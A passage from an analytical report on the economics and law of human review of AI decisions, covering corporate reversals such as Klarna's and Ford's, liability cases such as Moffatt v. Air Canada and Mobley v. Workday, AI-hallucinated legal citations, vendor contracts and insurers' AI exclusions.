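In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost, which lowered quality. Klarna began to recruit people again so that customers could always speak to a person. Siemiatkowski's statement is direct evidence that cost was a motive. Pressure from competitors, or from investors to whom Klarna was preparing to sell shares, is plausible but inferred.

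Klarna kept the assistant, and later in 2025 said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 agents. The company had given customers access to human agents again without going back to its old way of working. Its early satisfaction scores also didn't reveal problems with quality, possibly because they measured short, simple chats well but difficult cases badly.

Commonwealth Bank reversed its decision much faster. In July 2025, it announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal.

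In August, the bank apologised and said its assessment had overlooked relevant factors and the jobs were not redundant. Staff could keep their roles. The bank's stated reason for the cuts had been lower demand for its staff, though saving on wages is an obvious motive. Because the union also challenged the cuts, it is hard to know whether longer waits for customers would have led the bank to reverse its decision on their own.

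### Ford's veteran engineers

Ford hired 350 veteran engineers over three years, some of them former employees and others from suppliers, according to Fortune (2026). It brought them in to help find faults that its automated systems had missed. Retail Gazette's *Ford rehires veteran engineers as AI quality systems disappoint* (2026) quotes Ford executive Kumar Galhotra as saying that the company had relied "more and more on automated quality systems". The engineers now look for possible failures before a part reaches the factory.

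It is much less clear that Ford had dismissed these engineers because of AI. *Ford hires human engineers after AI layoffs* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that it had, while Motor1 says only that Ford may have rehired people it let go in favour of AI. *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality control fails* (Cabili, 2026) emphasises instead that many of the most experienced engineers had left before Ford could use their knowledge. Ford's executives admit they expected too much of AI and too little of experience, but it is still an inference that Ford chose to replace people with AI to cut costs or match competitors.

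The returning engineers also train junior staff and have rebuilt the AI tools to catch more defects. This fits Catalini and colleagues' worry that companies will run short of people experienced enough to judge AI's work. Ford could still hire such people, but a company that waited 20 years might not find them.

Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in a survey of problems during the first 90 days of ownership, according to HRreview's *Ford rehires 350 engineers after AI fails to deliver*. Chief executive Jim Farley said that Ford had saved hundreds of millions of dollars on warranty and recall costs, Cabili reports. Ford does not say how much of the improvement came from the engineers and how much from better AI tools, and a 90-day survey can't detect parts that fail after five years.

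### Which firms reversed

| Company | Who bore most of the harm | When the problem came to light | Motive for relying on automation | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (cloud service) | Amazon and some customers | At once | Inferred | Made peer review mandatory |
| Amazon (shopping site) | Amazon and shoppers | Within hours | Inferred | Promised more caution; disputes new approval rule |
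| Commonwealth Bank | Customers and staff | Within weeks | Cost, inferred | Restored 45 jobs |
| Klarna | Customers, then Klarna | After about a year | Cost, documented | Hired people and kept the AI |
| Ford | Ford and car owners | Over several years | Inferred | Hired experts and rebuilt its AI |
| Cigna | Patients | Often only on appeal | Cost, documented | Defended its process |
| UnitedHealth | Patients and families | Often only on appeal | Cost, inferred | Defended its process |

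Who a failure hurt predicts fairly well how the company responded. Amazon lost orders when its checkout failed, and Ford paid for repairs under warranty. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank risked losing customers who were unhappy with the service. But a wrongly denied health claim saves the insurer money unless the patient appeals, so the insurer's accounts don't show it as a failure.

How quickly a problem emerges is a weaker guide to whether a company changes course. Commonwealth Bank's problem emerged within weeks, but Ford's took years and Ford still changed course. Even a problem that emerges slowly seems to be enough to prompt a change if the company eventually bears the cost, as in Shapiro's model of reputation.

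Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, especially since reporters heard about them because something had gone wrong. Companies that dropped their reviewers without trouble, or quietly brought them back, would rarely make the news. Cigna and UnitedHealth also had a legal reason not to admit mistakes, since plaintiffs could use an admission in court.

Competition is not a documented motive in any of the seven cases. Saving money is a documented motive at Klarna and Cigna, and competition may have been behind it, but a monopolist would also want to save on wages. The cases therefore support the view that a firm's share of the loss affects whether it restores review, but they don't show whether competition led it to cut review.

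The effect of who is harmed also can't be fully separated from the effect of how quickly errors are discovered, because at the two insurers the errors were hidden and the victims were outside the company. A better test would be a company whose AI made mistakes that everyone noticed within days but that harmed only people who had never been its customers.

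## Whether the deployer pays for the harm

In the law-and-economics view, competition endangers safety only where firms escape the cost of their mistakes. If the home insurer paid for all the harm its AI did, *s* would equal 1 and review would save the insurer $6 a claim. It would keep review even after faster rivals had raised the full cost of review to $5.20.

That view is slightly too strong, because an insurer that paid for every mistake would still drop review if more than about 3.3% of claimants left over the wait, which would push the cost of review above $6. Still, deployers keep review when *s* is high in most of the cases considered so far, so a lot depends on how much of the harm the law makes them pay for.

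### Firms that cannot pay

Under strict liability, a firm pays whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) compares the two rules for a firm whose assets are smaller than the harm it might cause. A firm with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because it can't lose more than it has. It therefore takes too little care, and if its assets are low enough, it takes none. It may also take on work that isn't worth the risk, as when a utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

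The home insurer's system makes about 2,000 errors a year, each doing $500 of harm. Suppose instead that 25 years of errors all came in one year, when a fault affected 50,000 claims and did $25 million of harm. If handlers corrected 60% of these errors, they would reduce the harm to $10 million. Averaged over the 25 years, review would still prevent $6 of harm per claim and cost $4.

Under strict liability, an insurer with $10 million would lose all of it in the bad year with or without human review, so it would drop review. Under a negligence rule, an insurer that reviewed its claims would owe nothing if courts treated human review as proper care.

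| Insurer's assets | Saving per claim under strict liability | Saving per claim under negligence | Keeps a $4 review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $0 | $2.00 | Under neither rule |
| $12 million | $0.80 | $4.80 | Under negligence only |
| $18 million | $3.20 | $7.20 | Under negligence only |
| $25 million | $6.00 | $10.00 | Under both rules |

The insurer needs more than $20 million to keep review under strict liability, but only a little over $10 million under negligence. Shavell's general result is the same: negligence gives poorer firms a stronger reason to take care, because proper care removes the whole liability and not just part of it. (In practice, handlers would probably notice a fault this large and have the system switched off, so review would be worth more than the table shows.)

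The advantage of negligence is less certain for human review than for care in general. Shavell assumes that care takes effort but not money. MacMinn's *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002) shows that when care costs money, as human review does because handlers are paid, strict liability can lead a judgment-proof firm to take more care than negligence would. A negligence rule also requires courts to distinguish nominal review from real review. An insurer whose handlers approved 400 files an hour could offer their signatures as proof of care. Even if the review was real, customers would bear the $10 million of harm it missed.

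One remedy is to keep firms with too little money out of the market. In the example, requiring at least $20 million in assets would be enough to preserve review under either rule. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements can also exclude small firms whose work would have been worth the risk.

### Harm that nobody traces to the firm

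A rich firm can also have a low *s* if its victims don't sue. Economists have often treated firms that can't pay and firms that escape detection as the same problem, but Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* for separating them.

For a solvent insurer, the legal part of *s* is roughly the share of victims who realise they were wronged, times the share of those who seek compensation, times the share of their loss that they recover. Suppose 40% of the customers it wrongly refuses find out, a quarter of those seek compensation, and they recover 90% of their loss. Then *s* is 0.09, and review saves the insurer 54 cents a claim in legal costs.

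The second of these shares is low when many people each lose a small amount. Hardly anyone will pay a lawyer $300 an hour to recover $500, so an error that costs 10,000 customers $500 each may cost the insurer much less than one that costs a single customer $5 million.

Courts could in principle make up for missing claims by awarding damages greater than the harm. With *s* at 0.09, damages of about 11 times the loss would restore the insurer's incentive to review. The same award would add no incentive for a firm that couldn't pay the ordinary damages.

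### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling against a deployer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a British Columbia tribunal that hears small claims. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly answered that Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, published on another page of the site, allowed no such refunds after travel.

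Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information its chatbot gave. The tribunal disagreed because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot's answers were accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

For Moffatt's own loss, *s* was about 1. But if only one misled customer in 20 went to a tribunal, *s* for the whole group would be about 0.05. The decision doesn't bind other courts, though it makes it harder for a deployer to argue that it isn't responsible for its chatbot's mistakes. The tribunal also applied a form of negligence, so an airline that had tested its chatbot properly might have had a defence.

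### Job applicants and Workday

*Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023, concerns who should pay for harm when one company sells an AI system and another uses it. Workday sells software that compares job applicants with a vacancy and helps employers sort them. The plaintiffs allege that the software discriminated by race, sex, age and disability. They sued Workday rather than the employers that deployed the software.

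Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, has let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. She did so partly to avoid a gap in liability between vendors and employers, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). In June 2026, she also allowed claims under California law by people who lived and applied for jobs outside California, because Workday allegedly ran the screening from its California headquarters, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

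In May 2025, Lin provisionally approved the part of the case about age as a collective action, and more than 15,000 people have joined it. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked her to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request to sue as a class over the other kinds of discrimination. Workday says that it "made none of the decisions", that each employer switches on and configures the features, and that there is no evidence the software scored most of the 15,000. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

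The ruling on the class could affect *s* as much as who is found liable. Few people would sue alone over one rejected application, and an applicant rarely knows what software an employer used. Claims Journal reports that over 80% of American employers use AI tools in hiring, but that there has been little litigation over these tools, partly because, according to experts, applicants don't know about them.

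Two other developments could make discrimination cheaper for companies. According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January that federal age-discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from practices that merely have an unequal effect. If the courts agree, the age claims would be much harder to win. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing civil rights law on the basis of unequal effects alone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. That leaves more of the enforcement to private lawsuits.

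Employers can still be liable when vendors are liable too. The law firm Duane Morris warns employers in *The Class Action Weekly Wire* not to assume that only the vendor is liable. But if employers expected the vendor to pay, they would have less reason to check its rankings, while the vendor would have more reason to reduce errors.

### Lawyers who filed invented citations

Human review can lapse even when *s* is high. Lawyers who use AI have gone on filing citations to cases that don't exist, even though a judge or an opposing lawyer can look up a cited case in minutes and courts punish the person who signed the filing.

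Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and to 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The United States accounted for 1,492 of the 2,184 cases in the database on 10 October 2026, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026). A separate British list in Lee's *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026) includes both suspected and confirmed cases.

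New cases have become less frequent this year. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. At that pace the fourth quarter would total about 200, although the database is probably still missing some recent decisions.

Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models, which lower the error rate *p*, rather than to more checking. This fits a Stanford study, described by Gubailovsky in the Russian magazine TechInsider, which found that the newest models almost never invent references. The decline is therefore weak evidence that penalties made lawyers more careful.

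The penalties vary widely. A Delaware judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers but spared a third who had received the filing at the last minute, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a judge removed a lawyer from a case and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. In Ontario, a lawyer had to pay C$31,150 in costs, which an expert called the highest figure in Canada, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).

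Suppose checking every citation in a brief takes an hour, worth $300. If the draft has a 5% chance of containing an invented case and the court would spot it 90% of the time, checking pays when getting caught costs more than about $6,700. Some of these fines are lower than that, but a lawyer who is caught may also lose clients, the case or a licence, so checking should still be worthwhile for almost anyone who knows the odds. But liability can't make people check for errors they don't expect, and many of those caught probably thought the chance of an invented case was close to zero.

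The test has other limitations. The database includes people who represented themselves, who have no licence to lose. It also leaves out invented citations that no court noticed, and nobody knows how many filings used AI without any problems. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered, so the threat of punishment may be deterring most lawyers.

The firm may also pay nothing when its lawyer is fined. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed invented quotations from real decisions. His correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the decisions. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally but did not sanction the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. As invented cases become rarer, more of the remaining errors may be like this one,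 which a reader can find only by opening the decision.

Courts have ways to deter people who can't pay fines. In November 2026 the Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer over four invented cases and other violations, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). The lawyer owed more than $647,000 in judgments, so another fine might have had little effect. Courts can also require people to check their citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new rule that requires filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist.

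Scientific papers can be roughly compared with court filings, because an author who cites a paper that doesn't exist faces no opposing lawyer and is seldom fined. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 invented ones. Journals and the sites that host early drafts caught only a fraction of them. This total can't be compared directly with the court figures, which count decisions and leave out undetected errors, but the result is consistent with a low *s*.

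### How contracts divide the loss

When a deployer does have to pay, its contract with the vendor determines how much it can recover. Software vendors commonly limit their liability to about a year's fees. If the insurer pays $200,000 a year for its claims system and a fault costs it $5 million, it could recover at most 4% under such a limit. Bearing nearly all of the loss gives the insurer a reason to have people review the system's work.

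An indemnity, in which the vendor promises to reimburse the deployer, weakens the deployer's reason to review. If the vendor reimbursed half of what the insurer paid, *s* would halve, and even an insurer that had borne 80% of the harm would drop the $4 review. The vendor would have more reason to improve the system, but it can't see the insurer's files or supervise its handlers. A contract could keep the insurer reviewing by making reimbursement depend on a stated level of review.

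A contract between the vendor and the insurer divides only the amount that victims recover. If customers recover half of their losses, the two companies together bear half of the harm, however they split it.

A firm can also promise its own customers compensation, to show that people stand behind its AI-assisted work. Bauer points out that if a customer can prove a $500 failure only half the time, the firm must promise $1,000 to make the customer whole on average. Bauer adds that the promise is worthless if the firm doesn't have the money, and that a court may refuse to enforce it above the actual loss. In Bauer's account, American law allows only compensation, while English courts can enforce more where the customer has a legitimate interest to protect.

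### Deployers that cannot easily switch

Contracts give a deployer little protection if it can't afford to leave the vendor. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a vendor that chooses how much to reduce the risk of harm and how open to make its system to inspection. The deployer then decides how much to monitor the system. The evidence from monitoring is worth less to a deployer that can't credibly threaten to switch vendors or demand compensation.

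In the model, the share of the harm that a deployer can recover with good evidence is

δ ÷ (1 + switching cost)

where δ is the share it could recover if switching were free. (Burnat and Davidson write the switching cost as *s*, but it is unrelated to the deployer's share of the loss.) As the switching cost rises, the deployer monitors less, the vendor is less likely to face a penalty, and so the vendor does less to prevent harm. The vendor still produces whatever documents buyers require, because without them it would make no sale.

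In their worked example, harm has a 60% chance of occurring if the vendor does nothing.

| Situation | Switching cost | Deployer's monitoring | Vendor's reduction in risk | Remaining chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to switch, no independent audit | 9 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Easier to switch, no independent audit | 1 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 27% |
| Easier to switch, with independent audit | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |

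Easier switching more than triples monitoring and cuts the harm by about 27%. When independent audits are added, the vendor removes all the risk, so the deployer has nothing left to find and stops monitoring. Less monitoring is a good sign if the vendor has done enough to reduce the risk, as with the insurer that drops review after its error rate falls, but it is a bad sign if the vendor has done little.

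Burnat and Davidson also consider a penalty based on whether harm happened, regardless of what the deployer's monitoring or the vendor's records reveal. The vendor can't weaken this penalty by making its system hard to inspect, so the penalty works even where detection is weak. By their equations, a penalty of about 42% of the cost of the harm would eliminate the risk in this example, however expensive it was to switch.

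That result assumes that somebody can see the harm and connect it to the system. Burnat and Davidson call it a benchmark and don't claim that every harm is observed or compensated under existing liability law. A customer who never learns that a refusal was wrong would collect nothing. The numbers are also illustrative, and monitoring a vendor's product is different from reading individual claims. But many companies do find switching costly, according to VentureBeat's October survey.

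### European liability law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive comes close to making companies liable for outcomes, but mostly the companies that make AI. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. Someone harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, but does have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Bauer notes that courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence, and that they will be able to presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof too difficult.

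The directive covers manufacturers, including companies that build a product for their own use, as well as importers and businesses that substantially modify a product. A company that only licenses a finished system is usually none of these. The directive also covers only certain harms, mainly death and injury, damage to private property, and lost or corrupted private data. A customer whose floor rotted because an insurer's AI misjudged a leak might have a case against the developer, but one whose claim the AI wrongly refused would have lost only money and couldn't use the directive.

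The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to hold deployers liable. Victims would still have had to show fault, but the directive would have helped them get evidence from companies that made or used high-risk AI, and in some cases courts would have presumed that a company's fault caused the harm. The European Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme in February 2025 and, according to Burnat and Davidson, formally withdrew it that October. Bauer reports that no replacement is planned.

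When a deployer's AI wrongly refuses a European customer, the customer therefore has to rely mainly on the contract and national law. Under an ordinary fault rule, the customer must show what the company did wrong, but most of the evidence about how closely anyone reviewed the decision is in the company's files.

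## How insurers affect the decision to review

Even when the law makes a deployer pay for its AI's mistakes, much of the money may come from the deployer's own insurance. The home insurer buys such cover from another company, its underwriter, which pays most of what the home insurer owes to customers it has harmed. Whether this cover removes or preserves the home insurer's reason to review claims depends on the terms the underwriter sets.

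### Cover that discourages review and cover that rewards it

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when somebody else pays for the damage. Suppose customers recover 80% of the harm from the home insurer's mistakes (*s* = 0.8). Review saves the insurer $4.80 a claim and costs $4, so the insurer keeps it. Now suppose it buys a policy that pays 90% of its liability, at a premium that is the same with or without review. It then bears only 8% of the harm, so review saves it only 48 cents a claim, and it lays off the handlers.

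That decision raises the underwriter's expected payments from $2.88 to $7.20 per claim. If the underwriter can tell which customers review their AI's output, it can charge those customers $4.32 less per claim. That discount and the 48 cents together bring the home insurer's gain from review back to $4.80.

An underwriter could also refuse to pay unless the home insurer had reviewed the claim.

| Home insurer's cover | Its gain from reviewing a claim | Keeps a $4 review? |
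|---|---|---|
| None | $4.80 | Yes |
| 90% of liability, same premium for everyone | $0.48 | No |
| 90% of liability, cheaper with review | $4.80 | Yes |
| 90% of liability, but only with review | $7.68 | Yes |

The last figure is high because a home insurer that buys this policy and then stops reviewing pays the full $8 of liability per claim itself, instead of 32 cents. The $7.68 difference is more than the $6 of harm that review prevents, so a strict condition could preserve review that costs society more than it is worth. The condition's effect also depends on the underwriter finding out that review has stopped. The home insurer would keep reviewing only if it expected the underwriter to refuse about half of its losses after it stopped.

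Insurance pricing cannot do much to encourage review where victims recover little. In the earlier example of wrongly refused claims, *s* was 0.09. Reviewing those claims would save an insurer that covers 90% of the liability about 49 cents per claim, so it has no reason to offer a discount larger than that. An insurer can pass on the incentive that liability creates, but it has little reason to add to it.

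### Exclusions in ordinary business policies

Insurers wrote most business policies without considering AI. These policies neither include nor exclude losses connected with AI, which insurers call "silent AI". More than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may come from such policies, according to a report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) that Rosanes describes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. AIUC certifies and insures agents, so it gains if companies worry about their existing cover. But if the estimate is roughly right, most cover for agents resembles the second row of the table, because an underwriter that never considered AI cannot have based the premium on whether people review the AI's work.

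Some insurers are now removing this cover with AI exclusions. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, writes the standard wording that many American insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional forms for liability policies, according to Carrier Management.

| Form | What it removes when the harm arises from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) |
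| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under separate cover for products and completed work |

The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, so a language model that reads claims and drafts decisions would probably qualify. But the forms matter less to the home insurer than they first appear to, because a customer whose claim it wrongly refuses has usually lost money but suffered no injury or new damage. A company would look to its errors-and-omissions policy to cover that kind of loss.

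The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion, which removes cover for claims arising from any use of AI. It is for errors-and-omissions policies and those that protect directors, officers and people who manage benefit plans. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* points out that the exclusion's definition of AI could include software that companies have used for years. According to the law firm Lathrop GPM, "absolute" exclusions of this type also apply to claims over chatbots' statements, inadequate AI controls and the breach of any duty to oversee AI. A company accused of failing to check its AI would therefore have no cover for that accusation, however carefully it had checked.

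### How many insurers use them

Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had each filed by April to use the ISO forms or their own equivalents. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors, had counted 4,078 state-level filing records by 31 July, up from zero in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. The full number of insurers is unclear because one insurer can create many records. For example, 16 insurers that each filed for five kinds of policy in 49 states and the District of Columbia would produce 4,000.

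*Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, by the insurance agents' association Big "I", reports that seven insurers made over 60% of the generative AI exclusion filings between January and late April. It also explains that insurers often file a form to keep the option of using it, and then apply it only to some customers. AIG told the Financial Times that it had filed exclusions but had no plans to implement them, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*.

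Competition may do more than regulators to keep insurers from excluding AI from their policies. Regulators approved more than 80% of the requests for such exclusions from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. But Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, told Claims Journal, in an article that Carrier Management republished, that aggressive exclusions could make an insurer's policies less attractive, because almost every business now uses AI. Insurers that compete for customers may therefore keep covering AI under policies that don't mention it, which would leave those customers with little reason to check the AI's output.

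John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, raised a different objection to blanket exclusions in October 2026, saying they could create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. His colleague Nick Studer argued that it will be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of many losses. Marsh has a financial interest in arranging cover, but the objection is a good one. If an AI system proposes a payment based on a photograph that a contractor mislabelled, and a handler approves it, it is unclear whether an exclusion for harm "arising out of" AI would apply.

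Courts have not yet settled such questions. Policyholder Pulse, a blog for companies that buy insurance, notes that judges usually read exclusions narrowly and may reject a reading that leaves the customer with almost no cover. An insurer may also have to pay to defend a whole lawsuit if only part of it concerns AI. Until courts rule, a deployer whose policy has an exclusion can only guess at its own *s*.

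### Which firms an exclusion makes more careful

Suppose the underwriter adds an exclusion to the home insurer's flat-rate policy that clearly applies to its claims system. If the home insurer can pay for the harm and has read the policy, its share of the harm rises from 8% back to 80%. Review again saves it $4.80 a claim, so it rehires the handlers. The underwriter doesn't need to offer a discount, carry out an inspection, or know anything about how the home insurer handles claims.

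If the home insurer has not noticed the exclusion, it still believes that *s* is 0.08. It continues without handlers and owes customers about $800,000 a year, wrongly expecting the underwriter to pay $720,000 of that. Such mistakes are plausible. Rosanes explains that large construction companies employ risk managers who watch for new exclusions, while smaller contractors rely on their brokers. A contractor that used AI for a single estimate could lose cover for a later claim on the whole job. The broker Gallagher also warns in *What construction companies should know* that organisations may unknowingly accept uninsured risk.

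The law firm Fenwick, in *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, describes a less visible way to exclude AI losses, in which insurers narrow definitions or revise the basic policy without adding a labelled AI exclusion. Customers may discover the change only when they make a claim. The home insurer, with about 2,000 errors a year, would probably find out within months, but a firm whose AI makes one expensive mistake a decade could go uninsured for years before it had a reason to check.

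A judgment-proof firm may not respond to the exclusion even if it knows about it. In the earlier example of a fault that does $25 million of harm, a home insurer with $5 million in assets loses everything with or without review, so the exclusion gives it no new reason to check. Its customers are worse off, however, because they can now recover at most a fifth of their losses, when a policy that paid up to $20 million could have let them recover everything.

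Exclusions may also discourage good record-keeping. If cover depends on whether AI contributed to a loss, a deployer has some reason to keep poor records of what the system proposed and what the reviewer changed, even though it would need those records to measure the share of errors its reviewers catch. This is an inference about incentives, and there is no evidence yet that companies behave this way.

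### Policies written for AI

Some insurers are withdrawing from AI risks, while others sell policies specifically for them. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, and found that insurers were specialising in different risks. For example, Munich Re's public materials emphasise models that perform badly or get worse over time, while Armilla's emphasise invented output and wider liability. The comparison counts a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing mentions it, so it probably overstates what these policies would pay for.

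Testudo, which launched in January 2026, sells the policy that best fits the home insurer. The policy is for companies that build another firm's generative AI into their work, and it covers customers' financial losses from negligent errors in AI output, as well as injuries, property damage, defamation and leaked data, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Testudo promises not to require invasive, time-consuming audits. This makes the policy easier to buy, but makes a discount harder to give to a company whose handlers really read the files.

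Armilla requires continuing assessments of the model's quality, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*. In the decision rule, such assessments reward a lower error rate, *p*, but would not reward a high catch rate, *d*, unless the assessor also tested the reviewers. An underwriter might reasonably prefer to test only the model, since running it on 1,000 old claims is easier than finding out how carefully another company's reviewers read.

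When insurers exclude AI risks from their policies, many businesses cannot buy replacement cover. Trades Coverage found no state-licensed insurer selling contractors a standalone AI policy with approved wording. By contrast, separate cyber cover was already on sale when insurers excluded cyberattacks from general liability policies.

### Whether insurers ask about human review

Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan write on the law firm Slaughter and May's blog that some underwriters' questionnaires have begun to cover staff training, rules on acceptable use and "human-in-the-loop protocols". They expect the answers to have a growing influence on premiums, which suggests that the influence is still limited. Risk Management Magazine's *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (2026) advises companies to know exactly where human review is mandatory before anyone uses an AI system's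 output.

On other application forms, insurers ask only about the amount of AI. Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications* reports that one form from Philadelphia Indemnity requires applicants to estimate the percentage of their revenue that comes from AI software or services. The home insurer's revenue comes from home insurance, so it could answer "none" even if its AI decided every claim.

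A few insurers do more than ask questions. According to Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology*, some policy endorsements make a company's AI governance a condition of cover, so weak governance can affect whether the policy pays at all. This is close to the last row of the table, though governance is broader and vaguer than review. The speakers cited by Big "I" expect insurers to start making exceptions to their AI exclusions for uses that customers disclose and somebody can audit. Such exceptions would reward deployers for review, which the present absolute exclusions don't take into account.

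How well a condition requiring human review works depends on its wording. A health insurer whose doctors deny claims in 1.2 seconds each can truthfully answer that a person signs every denial. A form would be more useful if companies had to report the measures that Kasneci and Kasneci propose for detecting nominal review, such as the minutes spent per case.

### Insurers as private regulators

Law professors disagree about how much insurers can do to make their customers safer. Ben-Shahar and Logue make the optimistic case in the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, which condenses their 2012 law review article. An insurer has already collected the premium when a loss occurs, so it saves money on every loss it prevents. It sees many customers' accidents and can learn which precautions work. If it finds a cheap precaution, it can require customers to take it, charge less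 than its rivals and win business from them, so competition between insurers increases safety.

Ben-Shahar and Logue's examples come mostly from older risks. Insurers developed many of the fire-prevention standards that builders and lawmakers later accepted. Car insurers often took 20% off the premium for drivers who installed an antitheft transmitter. In workers' compensation, which pays employees injured at work, insurers adjust each employer's premium to its past injuries, and Ben-Shahar and Logue cite direct evidence that this has made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, applies the argument to AI, with fire insurance in Benjamin Franklin's Philadelphia as its model. Dattani and Kvist co-founded AIUC, and Trout consults for it.

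Ben-Shahar and Logue also explain how an insurer can deal with false promises without inspecting every customer. It can accept each application as written, investigate only the few customers who later make a claim, and cancel the policy of any who lied about something important. If the home insurer had stated that handlers spent six minutes on each file, and its records showed nine seconds, it could lose its own cover when it most needed it.

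The main objection to calling this regulation is that much of it only offsets the moral hazard that the insurance itself creates. In the example, the $4.32 discount restores the $4.80 incentive the home insurer had before it bought any cover. To make the home insurer safer than it would be uninsured, an underwriter has to know something useful that the home insurer does not, such as which form of review catches the most errors.

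Workers' compensation is also an unusually favourable case. Employees usually know when they are hurt, and they do not have to prove that the employer was at fault. A large employer has enough injuries each year for its premium to reflect its own record. The home insurer is similarly large. Its yearly liability would be about $320,000 with review and $800,000 without, a difference that any underwriter would notice. A law office that files 40 briefs a year might go a decade without a serious AI error whether or not anyone checked them, so an underwriter could learn almost nothing from its record.

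### What happened with cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which pays for data breaches and similar attacks, is the closest recent test of whether insurers improve companies' practices. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to help the market grow, in the hope that insurers would spread good security practices. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that the market grew but insurers did not spread those practices. Insurers relied mainly on long questionnaires to assess security, and most of them set prices by a company's revenue and industry, so better security did little to lower the premium. A sharp rise in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 took them by surprise, and they raised premiums steeply.

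Other articles judge insurers' record on cybersecurity more favorably. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication (asking for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone) standard. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, on the OECD's AI policy site, also says that insurers' requirements improved security at many companies.

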